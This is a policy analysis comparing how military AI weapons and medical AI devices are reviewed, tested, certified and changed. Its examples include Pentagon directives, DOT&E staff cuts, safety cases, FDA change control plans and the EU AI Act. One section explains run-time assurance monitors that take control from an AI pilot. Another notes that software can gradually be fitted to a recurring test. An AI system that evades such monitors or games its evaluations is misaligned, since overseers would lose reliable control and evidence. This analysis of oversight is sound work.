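The AI company Anthropic tried to limit military use of its models by contract. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang reports that Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk. NSPM-11 goes further and directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The government has good reason to want this, because soldiers could die if a supplier switched off a system during an operation. But the rule also stops a maker from withdrawing a model it has found to be dangerous unless the government agrees, whereas the maker of a medical device could withdraw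 its product. Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's response to Anthropic. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation, while in September an appeals court upheld another by two votes to one, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). So far, a supplier can refuse to sell on the Pentagon's terms, with serious consequences, but it can't count on keeping its own limits in a military contract. Even if it could, the Pentagon might buy from a competitor that sets none.

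### The case for speed and the case for review

The best argument for approving military AI quickly comes from electronic warfare. If an enemy jams the radio link, a munition that has to wait for an operator's approval can't attack. Just Security reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed a loitering munition called the V2U in February 2025 that can reportedly find and attack targets without any link. If a comparable weapon is fielded a year late, soldiers who face such munitions could die as a result. Supporters add that good target recognition can make attacks more precise and spare civilians.

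Technology also changes faster than the rules that govern it. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a new policy could be outdated within six months. The Pentagon is reorganising to buy drones faster. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for autonomous warfare is due to start working by October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the laws the command needs, Hegseth can delegate existing powers to it.

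These are good reasons to decide quickly, but they don't show that senior review slows the Pentagon down. Apparently no weapon had entered senior review by 2022, so it can't have directly delayed many weapons before then. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. Many of those weapons are probably already exempt from senior review because they defend bases or vehicles under an operator's supervision, so their delays must come mostly from elsewhere.

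Review can serve military interests as well as protect civilians. Gallego warns that an enemy could deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting friendly troops or people in an allied country. If the ally then closed its bases to American forces, the loss would far outweigh the value of the munition. Ordinary testing might miss this danger, because engineers look for ways the software can fail and may not think about who would gain from a particular failure. An official responsible for relations with allies is more likely to consider that.

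Senior review can't catch every error, though. NOTUS reports that American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that their reportedly outdated data listed as a military site. A perfectly reliable missile would still have hit the school, so preventing such an error requires checks on the data and software that produce the targets, which the directive may not cover.

On the present evidence, the Pentagon should keep both approvals and limit how long officials can take to decide. With 30 days for each stage, senior review would add at most two months to a programme that usually takes years, and the waiver would remain for real emergencies. Preparing a request mostly involves testing and legal review, which the service has to do anyway. The Pentagon could also publish how many weapons it reviews, refuses and exempts by waiver each year.

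### Britain, France and NATO

Britain's main rules are in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), which the defence ministry issued in November 2024. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the standard in JSP 936 is "appropriate human oversight", which is little more precise than the American phrase.

JSP 936 covers AI throughout defence, whereas Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems. Each main part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for whether its projects follow the rules. Project teams assess ethical risks, such as harm to civilians or loss of human control, and repeat the assessment as the system develops. More serious risks need approval from more senior people.

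Britain's wider coverage is an advantage. The American directive does not cover software that ranks wounded soldiers for evacuation, but a British team would have to consider whether the ranking was fair, and might notice that it put prisoners last. A named officer also gives investigators someone to question when a system fails. But that officer works for the organisation that wants the system, and a team that assesses its own risks may underestimate them. For an autonomous weapon, a well-written form is probably less likely to be enough under the American process, which requires signatures from three senior officials in different offices.

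The British ministry also has an AI ethics panel, whose members have come from defence, industry, universities and civil society. It advised on the principles in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the ministry's 2022 policy on military AI, but it cannot approve or block a system. Like the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, it can help officials ask better questions, though it does not see how they answer them in a particular case.

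France's Defence Ethics Committee, which the armed forces minister set up in 2020, is also advisory, but it has given a more definite answer than the British panel. In a 2021 opinion, it rejected lethal weapons that act entirely outside human control, but accepted those with some autonomous functions if they stay under human command and meet further conditions. The loitering munition would test that distinction, because a commander who sets its target type, area and search time keeps some control but doesn't know which vehicle it will hit.

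NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI require clear human responsibility. In 2022, NATO members created a Data and AI Review Board to help put these principles into practice. At its first meeting, in February 2023, the board began work on a certification standard to help companies and institutions check their AI projects against international law and NATO's values. NATO said the standard would be ready by the end of that year, but doesn't seem to have published a finished version.

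The standard could have given small ministries a common list of evidence to demand from suppliers. It would also have helped allies who fight side by side. A Dutch unit, for example, has good reason to ask how an American munition distinguishes Dutch vehicles from enemy ones. The standard would not have given NATO a veto, because each member decides which weapons its own forces use.

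## Military testing and safety cases

The officials who approve a loitering munition rely on two kinds of test. Developmental testing checks whether the weapon meets its specification. Operational testing checks whether ordinary troops can do their job with it against a realistic enemy.

### Developmental and operational testing

Suppose the specification requires the munition to recognise 90% of tanks from a kilometre away. In developmental tests, engineers fly it past parked tanks in sunshine, rain and dusk. They change one condition at a time to find the cause of each failure, and fix faults as they go.

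In an operational test, soldiers with normal training launch a munition without an engineer's help. The opposing force moves its tanks, hides them under nets, sets out decoys and jams the radio. Testers count the hits on tanks and on anything else. They also record how often the munition fails to launch and whether the soldiers understand what it is doing.

A munition that meets its specification can still fail in the field, for instance if soldiers need 20 minutes to program it and the target tanks have left by then. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical scores for AI systems may not match their performance in operations.

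AI also makes it harder to generalise from either kind of test. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that "black box" components leave performance unknown in untested scenarios, and that the Pentagon's measures of how well people and autonomous systems work together are not yet mature. It advises testers to break the mission and the system into parts, test repeatedly and combine the evidence. Operational testers have had their own rules for AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101*, since December 2024.

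### The test director's independence

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983. The office oversees operational tests of major weapons, approves the test plans, and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress. According to the watchdog group POGO, troops had previously received weapons without adequate testing, including the M16 rifle, which failed in combat.

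Under U.S. law (*10 USC 139*), the president appoints a civilian as director of operational test and evaluation, with the Senate's consent, and must tell Congress the reasons for any dismissal. *10 USC 2399* (since renumbered) bars a manufacturer's employees from helping to conduct the operational test of its major weapon, unless they would also support that weapon in combat.

Unlike a notified body, the director therefore has no client to lose. But the director works for the defense secretary, who wants the weapons and can cut the office's staff. A major programme normally needs the director's report before full production, but the report doesn't have to be favourable.

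DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) suggests that operational testing finds many shortcomings. In the year to September 2025, the office judged 4 of 11 systems fully effective in their missions and 3 of 13 fully suitable, which mainly means reliable, safe and easy enough for troops to use. Over the previous nine years, it judged 53% fully effective and 48% fully suitable. The drop could be partly chance. If standards and weapons had not changed, results at least this poor would still occur about 21% of the time for effectiveness and 6% for suitability. The nine-year figures are more informative, and they show that roughly half of the weapons fell short in some way.

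DOT&E considered the testing fully adequate in only 16 of 26 evaluations. Common problems included testing systems that differed from the ones troops received and relying on simulations that nobody had properly checked against reality.

### The 2025 staff cuts

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to drop functions that the law did not require. His order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), presented those functions as an obstacle to getting the best weapons to troops quickly.

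GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's spending watchdog, lists 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. Other sources give different starting totals. The Washington Times (2025) reported 82 civilian employees, while Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised posts. By any of these counts, the order removed more than half of the civilian positions.

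The number of programmes DOT&E oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some had finished testing or ended, and DOT&E decided it no longer needed to oversee others. According to Military Times, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. Staff feared that the armed services could use this route to avoid tests the law requires. The reorganisation also closed the directorate that dealt with emerging technologies.

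Staff told GAO that they now oversaw more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO identified no case of this, which is only mildly reassuring because an office with fewer testers is also less likely to find such shortfalls.

The motive for the cuts matters for the office's independence. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites sources who said Hegseth cut DOT&E's staff partly because it planned to oversee the test plans for Golden Dome, a missile defence project. If they are right, the office lost staff partly for doing its job, and the legal protection for its director did not prevent the cuts.

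Outsiders have also lost easy access to the results. On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. An official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). But POGO points out that the law requires an unclassified annual report. The files were still on the Pentagon's site on 17 August for anyone who knew the addresses, according to POGO, so a foreign intelligence service would have had little trouble finding them.

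### What the latest annual report says about AI

In its introduction and resources chapter, DOT&E treats AI largely as a problem of test capacity. It wants better facilities for imitating enemies who use AI. It also wants proper surveys of operators' workload and frustration, since AI will change how they work.

In its *Test and Evaluation Resources* chapter, DOT&E asks for a credible "synthetic range" for autonomous systems, which would connect real hardware and software to simulated surroundings. It also says that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems takes expertise in software integration and data analysis. Recent cuts have already removed some of the people the Pentagon needed, and DOT&E plans to study which skills testers now lack.

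One of DOT&E's own projects uses machine learning to help aircraft recognise and counter heat-seeking missiles. In a large set of simulated engagements, the new algorithms identified known missile signatures faster and more accurately than the algorithms now in service. That result justifies more work, but it can't show how the new algorithms would handle a missile with an unfamiliar signature.

DOT&E also wants to reduce or even eliminate the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Amy Henninger, the director since March 2026, supported closer integration before her appointment, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Nominee Favors DT/OT Integration and Increased Automation*. There is a good case for this with AI, because faults are cheaper to fix early and, as DOT&E argued in its previous annual report, software and AI models are too complex to test adequately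 in dedicated operational tests alone. But the maker's data could come to dominate the evidence. The Pentagon could share data throughout development and still keep a final trial that the maker neither designs nor runs.

### A safety case for the loitering munition

A safety case connects test results to a specific claim about a weapon's safety and states the assumptions the argument depends on. Test results alone, however many, don't establish that a weapon is safe enough.

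For the loitering munition, the top claim might be that a trained crew can launch it at tanks in open country, for a search of up to ten minutes, with no more than a 1 in 100 chance that it mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank. With invented test results, the case could look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The software mistakes at most 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks | 11 mistakes in trials with 2,000 vehicles, which puts the true rate below about 0.9% with 95% confidence | Vehicles and weather in the trials resemble those in the war |
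| The munition stays in its permitted area and stops searching after ten minutes | Test flights with satellite navigation jammed, and tests of the timer | The enemy has no form of jamming that the testers left out |
| On average, at most one civilian vehicle enters the area during a search | Drone footage from the preceding days | Traffic stays the same until the launch |
| Crews respect the limits on place and time | Operational tests with ordinary soldiers | Crews under fire behave as they did in the tests |

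With one vehicle per search and an error rate of 1%, the risk is 1 in 100, as stated in the top claim. Officials and lawyers still have to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

The weakest part of the safety case is its assumption about traffic. If people flee a nearby town and 60 civilian vehicles cross the area in ten minutes, the chance of at least one mistake rises to about 45%, even though every test result in the table is still correct.

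The designers could require a fresh look at the area just before launch. They could also make the munition abort its attack if it detects more than three moving vehicles of any kind, since counting vehicles is easier than telling a tank from a tractor. But the munition would then also turn away from a column of tanks, so the commander would lose some good targets.

### How British defence uses safety cases

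British defence has long used safety cases for ships, aircraft and weapons. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2024) covers them alongside risk assessment in the ministry's general safety rules. Typically, the project team is responsible for the case and the manufacturer supplies much of the evidence. In military aviation, a senior "duty holder" is personally accountable for keeping the risk to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

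A safety case can also give false comfort. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case had missed the key dangers and left about 40% of the identified hazards open. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they filled in the document to support that assumption.

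Safety cases for military AI could easily become a formality. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024) record a warning that ethical risk assessments must not become a "tick-box exercise". A useful precaution would be to pay someone outside the project to argue that a munition is unsafe, and to make the duty holder read that argument as well as the safety case.

### Airworthiness and run-time assurance

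Military aircraft also need airworthiness certification, which confirms that they can fly safely within stated limits. In the United States, each armed service certifies its own aircraft. Britain has a separate Military Aviation Authority, which the Ministry of Defence created after Haddon-Cave's review.

Engineers normally certify flight software by writing down what it must do and tracing each requirement to the code and to a test. This doesn't work well for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training and nobody can point to the lines of code that make the aircraft turn left.

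With run-time assurance, the AI flies the aircraft while a simple monitor checks its height, speed and position many times a second. If the aircraft gets too close to a limit, the monitor hands control to a simpler program that engineers have already verified. Reviewers can then focus their strictest checks on the monitor, the switch and the backup rather than on the AI.

The monitor has to act early enough for the backup to succeed. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 150 metres per second and the monitor takes half a second to react. The aircraft loses 75 metres in that time. If the backup can slow the descent by 40 metres per second every second, it needs another 281 metres to level out. The monitor therefore has to take over at least 356 metres above the lowest safe height. A larger margin would be safer but would leave the AI less room to manoeuvre.

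The best-known test aircraft for this approach is the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School. AI programs first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 they flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other. If a program pushes the X-62A past its set limits, the aircraft disconnects the program and returns to its ordinary flight controls. Safety pilots were also on board, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported that the pilots never had to take over during the dogfights.

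These protections let the team experiment quickly. Over 21 flights, it changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, which would have been reckless without a reliable way to disconnect the AI. The flights provide evidence about flight safety but don't establish that an AI can choose lawful targets.

Run-time assurance works for limits that instruments can measure. A verified timer and position check could keep the loitering munition inside its permitted area and end its search on time. No simple backup can check whether the vehicle ahead is a tank, because a munition with such a backup wouldn't need the AI. The backup also needs a safe action to take when it intervenes. An aircraft can usually climb, but a munition that is low on power over a town may have nowhere harmless to come down.

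### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot air defence system had been in service for many years when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003. It can identify incoming missiles and fire at them largely automatically, under human supervision. On the night of 22–23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

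The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found several causes. Patriot's software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria for that classification were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's electronic challenge, had probably failed. The battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so its crew lacked a full picture of the airspace.

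The crew could have prevented the attack, but they had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's wartime performance in a 2005 report. It judged the system a success against Iraqi missiles but found three main weaknesses. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed badly, Patriot batteries shared too little information with other forces, and the operating procedures were too automatic. Those procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in the war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

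Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about 1 in 20,000. If every sortie carried that risk, a test with 500 friendly flights would have had only about a 2% chance of producing a shootdown, so a realistic test could easily have missed the final error.

But testers could have known that something was wrong without seeing a shootdown. The board noted that the identification problem had already appeared in many training exercises, and nobody had fixed it. In a safety case, "friendly aircraft will identify themselves" would have been an assumption with evidence against it. An official who had to sign that case might have demanded a repair, or at least stopped crews from relying on the automatic procedures when many friendly aircraft were flying.

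### Can an army at war afford to test?

Hegseth argued for speed in November 2025, as Military Times reports: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." On this view, delay leads to soldiers' deaths, and combat is a more realistic test than any range.

This is a strong argument against long tests, but a short test can still find the worst faults. Suppose jamming makes the munition miss half the time. In 20 launches against a jammer, it would have a more than 99% chance of missing at least five times. Without this test, soldiers would discover the fault in battle, after the army had bought thousands of munitions. The same 20 launches would have an 82% chance of not revealing a fault that occurs once in 100 uses, so commanders would still need tight limits on where and when to use the weapon.

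Testing could also be faster. CNAS wants the Pentagon's safety rules for tests to reflect that uncrewed aircraft crashes put fewer lives at risk. According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), GAO made 13 recommendations after finding that Pentagon policy did not fully match good practice elsewhere, which includes involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds, using digital models and collecting users' feedback throughout.

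Combat is a poor substitute for some tests because soldiers may never learn that a munition hit a farmer's tractor behind enemy lines. In his June 2026 letter, Senator Gallego asked whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has any staff dedicated to addressing civilian harm when it develops and tests weapons.

An army in a hurry could therefore test briefly for large faults, field the munition under narrow limits and relax those limits as evidence accumulates. It should be much less willing to leave faults unrepaired once testers have found them. Exercises exposed Patriot's identification problem before the war, when there was still time to fix it.

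## Changes after certification

A certificate covers the version that the assessor examined. A mechanical device may stay the same for years, but the maker of a stroke program may want to retrain it within months, and hospitals keep replacing the scanners that supply its images. Requiring a full review for every retraining would delay improvements for patients, including repairs to known faults, but without any full reviews the certificate would soon no longer match the program in use. As a compromise, regulators in both America and Europe approve some future changes in advance.

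### Change control plans in the United States

Congress wrote this compromise into American law in December 2022, although Covington dates the first such approvals to 2020. A maker can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application to the FDA, whichever of the three routes it uses. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make the planned changes without applying again.

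FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the planned changes and the performance that the changed device should reach. The FDA recommends a small number of changes, each specific enough to test.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It fixes the pass mark in advance.
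- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable, and its maker has a plan to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The retrained model can now also predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new application before it can advertise this ability, because the plan does not include a test of it.

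A maker that departs from its plan may also need a new application, even for a change that the plan lists. If it releases a significant change without one, the FDA can seize the product or seek an injunction.

### Retraining a stroke program for a new scanner

On 13 July 2026, the FDA cleared Rapid VO, iSchemaView's stroke-alert program, along with a plan for changing it. In the company's test, the program detected 108 of 113 blockages, a sensitivity of 95.6%. The plan allows the company to retrain the model for new CT scanners.

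If a hospital buys a type of scanner that Rapid VO has never processed, the company collects scans from it, has experts label them and retrains the model. It then tests the new version on the original cases, the new cases and both together. The lower bound of the 95% confidence interval must be at least 80% for both overall sensitivity and overall specificity. The new version must also come within an agreed margin of the authorised one for each scanner manufacturer, age group, sex, blockage location and image slice thickness. The public summary doesn't give those margins.

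A pooled result can hide weak performance on the scanner that prompted the retraining. Suppose the new version detects 106 of the original 113 blockages and 52 of 60 on the new scanner. Its combined sensitivity is 91%, with a confidence interval that starts at 86%, so it passes the overall test. On the new scanner alone, its sensitivity is 87% and the interval starts at 76%.

The comparison by manufacturer is supposed to detect this, but it needs a good baseline. For Toshiba scanners, the baseline is three blockages, of which Rapid VO detected two. The confidence interval for that detection rate runs from 21% to 94%, so almost any later result would be consistent with it. The overall threshold is also loose. A new version could miss 14 of the original 113 blockages and still pass, although the authorised version missed 5.

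If the new version fails, the FDA expects the company to record the failure and not release the update. Hospitals keep the old version, which nobody has shown to work on the new scanner. The company can test again if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a batch of damaged files. Reviewers should watch that exception closely, because a version with a 30% chance of passing each test has a 66% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests.

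One advantage of the plan over a chain of 510(k) clearances is that small losses can't build up unnoticed from version to version. The FDA wants makers to compare each new version with the original device as well as the latest one, and Rapid VO's subgroup results from 2026 remain the baseline for all later changes.

At least one maker has already used its plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, and the company ran the final test on patients whose data it had not used for retraining.

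### Few plans, and thin public records

*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois et al., 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had such a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

Two other counts together already exceed that figure of 43. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024 alone, and *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found another 22 in radiology in 2025. Inconsistent FDA records may be part of the reason. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices with plans, the agency's database didn't match the device's summary. In June 2024 the FDA had to correct its clearance letter for a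 stroke program from Brainomix, because the letter mentioned a plan that the company had never submitted.

Dabek and colleagues found that the public record for 72% of the plans included all four elements they looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and arrangements for notifying users. In a separate review of radiology plans, the summaries scored an average of 5 out of 8 for completeness, and none described continuous monitoring or a level of decline that would trigger retraining. Rapid VO's summary, published after that review, does include a trigger. Both studies assessed what makers publish, so a plan that scored poorly may still be a good one that only the FDA has seen.

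Dabek and colleagues consider the low numbers a missed opportunity and say the barriers are still unidentified. One may be that a plan requires a maker to know early what it will want to change. Getting a change cleared without a plan can also be quick. Viz.ai got a modified version of its stroke program cleared this way in 22 days.

### Substantial modification in Europe

The AI Act's rules on changes will apply to medical devices from August 2028. Under Article 3(23), a change is a "substantial modification" if the maker did not plan for it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment. The system doesn't need a new assessment if the maker settled the change in advance and described it in the technical documentation.

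*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of planned changes has to be. One notified body might accept "retraining for new CT scanners", while another might demand the test sets and thresholds. A company could reasonably submit the plan it wrote for the FDA and ask whether it is detailed enough.

The MDR's test for changes differs from the Act's. A maker must tell its notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices. For a device whose file the notified body assessed individually, such as one in class III, the maker also needs approval for any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. European regulators have published guidance on "significant" changes, MDCG 2020-3, but it concerns devices still on sale under pre-MDR certificates.

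The two tests could therefore give different results. Retraining that a maker planned in advance would not be a substantial modification under the AI Act, but the notified body might still have to approve it under the MDR. The plan would then not have saved the maker any time. Notified bodies could avoid this by agreeing with the maker, at the first assessment, which planned changes they will want to review again.

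### When a weapon's software changes

The ICRC's guide to legal reviews advises states to review a weapon again after modifying it. For a loitering munition that attacks tanks, a repair to the battery display would hardly need another review. Retraining the software to recognise tanks under a new type of camouflage net might, because the new version could also mistake more tractors for tanks. Adding lorries to the list of targets certainly would, because civilians also drive lorries.

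The Pentagon's January 2023 directive takes a similar approach. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures come to differ substantially from those that officials approved. As in Europe, the rule's effect depends largely on how officials interpret "substantially".

Wartime development strains both kinds of review. If developers update the munition every two weeks, they produce 26 versions a year. Even if officials took only 30 days to decide on a version, two newer ones would be ready by then. Meanwhile, a new form of jamming could make the approved version useless.

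Defence ministries could borrow the change control plan. Reviewers would approve a munition together with a list of permitted changes, and independent testers would run every update on stored footage that the developers had never seen. Suppose the software must mistake no more than 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks, and the footage shows 2,000 civilian vehicles. An update that made up to 12 mistakes would meet that limit with 95% confidence and could go to the troops the next day, while one that made 13 or more would go back to the developers. Adding a new type of target, enlarging the search area or removing the need for an operator's approval would still require a full review.

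Stored footage includes only conditions that somebody has already filmed. Developers who learn their score every two weeks may also gradually fit the software to the test. Testers would have to keep adding recent footage from the front and removing old footage.

### When the supplier changes the model

A device built on someone else's general-purpose model can change without its maker doing anything. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the model's supplier may influence what the device refuses to discuss, how it formats answers and which version it runs on, while the maker may have little access to information about the model. If a supplier trained its model to avoid conversations about suicide, the change might suit a general assistant, but a therapy chatbot built on the model could stop asking depressed patients whether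 they are safe.

In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asks how makers should detect and evaluate such changes. The options under consideration range from a note in the maker's own records to FDA authorisation before the change, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The information suppliers could voluntarily file with the agency might include commitments to announce updates, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

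For now, makers have to protect themselves through contracts and testing. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells this kind of work, advises them to negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of changes. It has also proposed rerunning a performance test every night. Suppose the therapy chatbot's maker stores 500 conversations with patients in crisis, and the chatbot normally mishandles 2% of them, or 10. The number of failures will vary because the chatbot's answers do, but it would reach 20 by chance only about once a year. If an unannounced update raised the failure rate to 6%, the first night's test would have about a 98% chance of reaching 20 failures.

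Neither measure helps much if the supplier retires the model. The maker would need to switch to another, and its change control plan probably wouldn't cover that. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says such a plan does not give blanket permission for "unrestricted model replacement". If the supplier gave 90 days' notice and the maker had a tested replacement ready on the first day, an FDA review of 142 days, the median for AI devices in 2025, would still leave patients without the chatbot for more than seven weeks.

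The AI Act generally requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them up-to-date documentation, but it doesn't require them to keep old versions running. A maker can keep a version running itself if it uses a model released for download, but it then has to find and fix the model's security flaws. The White House's June memorandum restricts suppliers' changes to military models, but no comparable rule protects hospitals.

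### What monitoring has to catch

Performance can also fall without any change to the software, for example when a hospital upgrades its scanners or starts to treat different patients. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that American quality rules require new testing after a design change, whereas generative AI may drift without any distinct change. Monitoring therefore has to measure accuracy continuously, as well as after each update.

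Rapid VO's plan provides for retraining if sensitivity or specificity drifts by more than 10%, but the public summary doesn't explain how the company will measure drift in hospitals. A single hospital sees too few strokes to notice such a decline quickly, but pooled results would show it. If sensitivity fell from 96% to 86% at 20 hospitals that each treat 50 patients with a blocked artery a year, the software would miss 35 of these patients a quarter instead of 10. The hospitals already have the radiologists' reports, so a computer could compare the reports with the alerts and send any mismatch to a person.

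The FDA also suggests that makers explain how they will track misdiagnoses that don't count as adverse events, and whether they could return devices to an earlier version. Both explanations would be more useful as requirements. According to Malek's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency asked the public in September 2025 how to measure AI devices' performance in use, so it had evidently not settled on a method.

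Innolitics supports the discussion paper's proposal to accept less certainty before sale in exchange for better monitoring afterwards, because a pre-launch study tests one version at one moment and can bankrupt a small company. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them, and that it may need new legal powers to enforce monitoring. The approach is reasonable for a stroke alert, since a radiologist reads every scan anyway. It is much riskier for a chatbot that treats patients at home without supervision, because a fault could go unnoticed until a patient dies.

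### Reporting and suspension

If a device may have caused serious harm, legal deadlines start when the maker or hospital learns of the event.

| Who reports | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| American maker, to the FDA | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public |
| American hospital | Death, to the FDA and the maker; serious injury, to the maker | 10 working days |
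| European maker, to a national authority | Serious threat to public health | 2 days |
| European maker, to a national authority | Death or unexpected serious decline in health | 10 days |
| European maker, to a national authority | Other serious incidents | 15 days |

For medical devices, the AI Act will add only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights law, such as discrimination, normally within 15 days. Armed forces have no comparable duty to report a weapon's errors to an outside safety regulator.

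The maker of a medical device can withdraw it, and a hospital can switch it off without asking anyone. In Europe, the notified body can suspend the device's certificate, and national authorities can order it off the market. The FDA can order a recall if a device would probably cause serious harm or death. A commander can stop using a munition, and the ministry can withdraw it from every unit, but nobody outside the government has a regulator's power to order its withdrawal.

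Another, less drastic response is to return the software to the last version that worked. This is often the safest choice in a hospital, provided the old version still works with the current scanners. On a battlefield, the enemy may already have learned to jam the old version.
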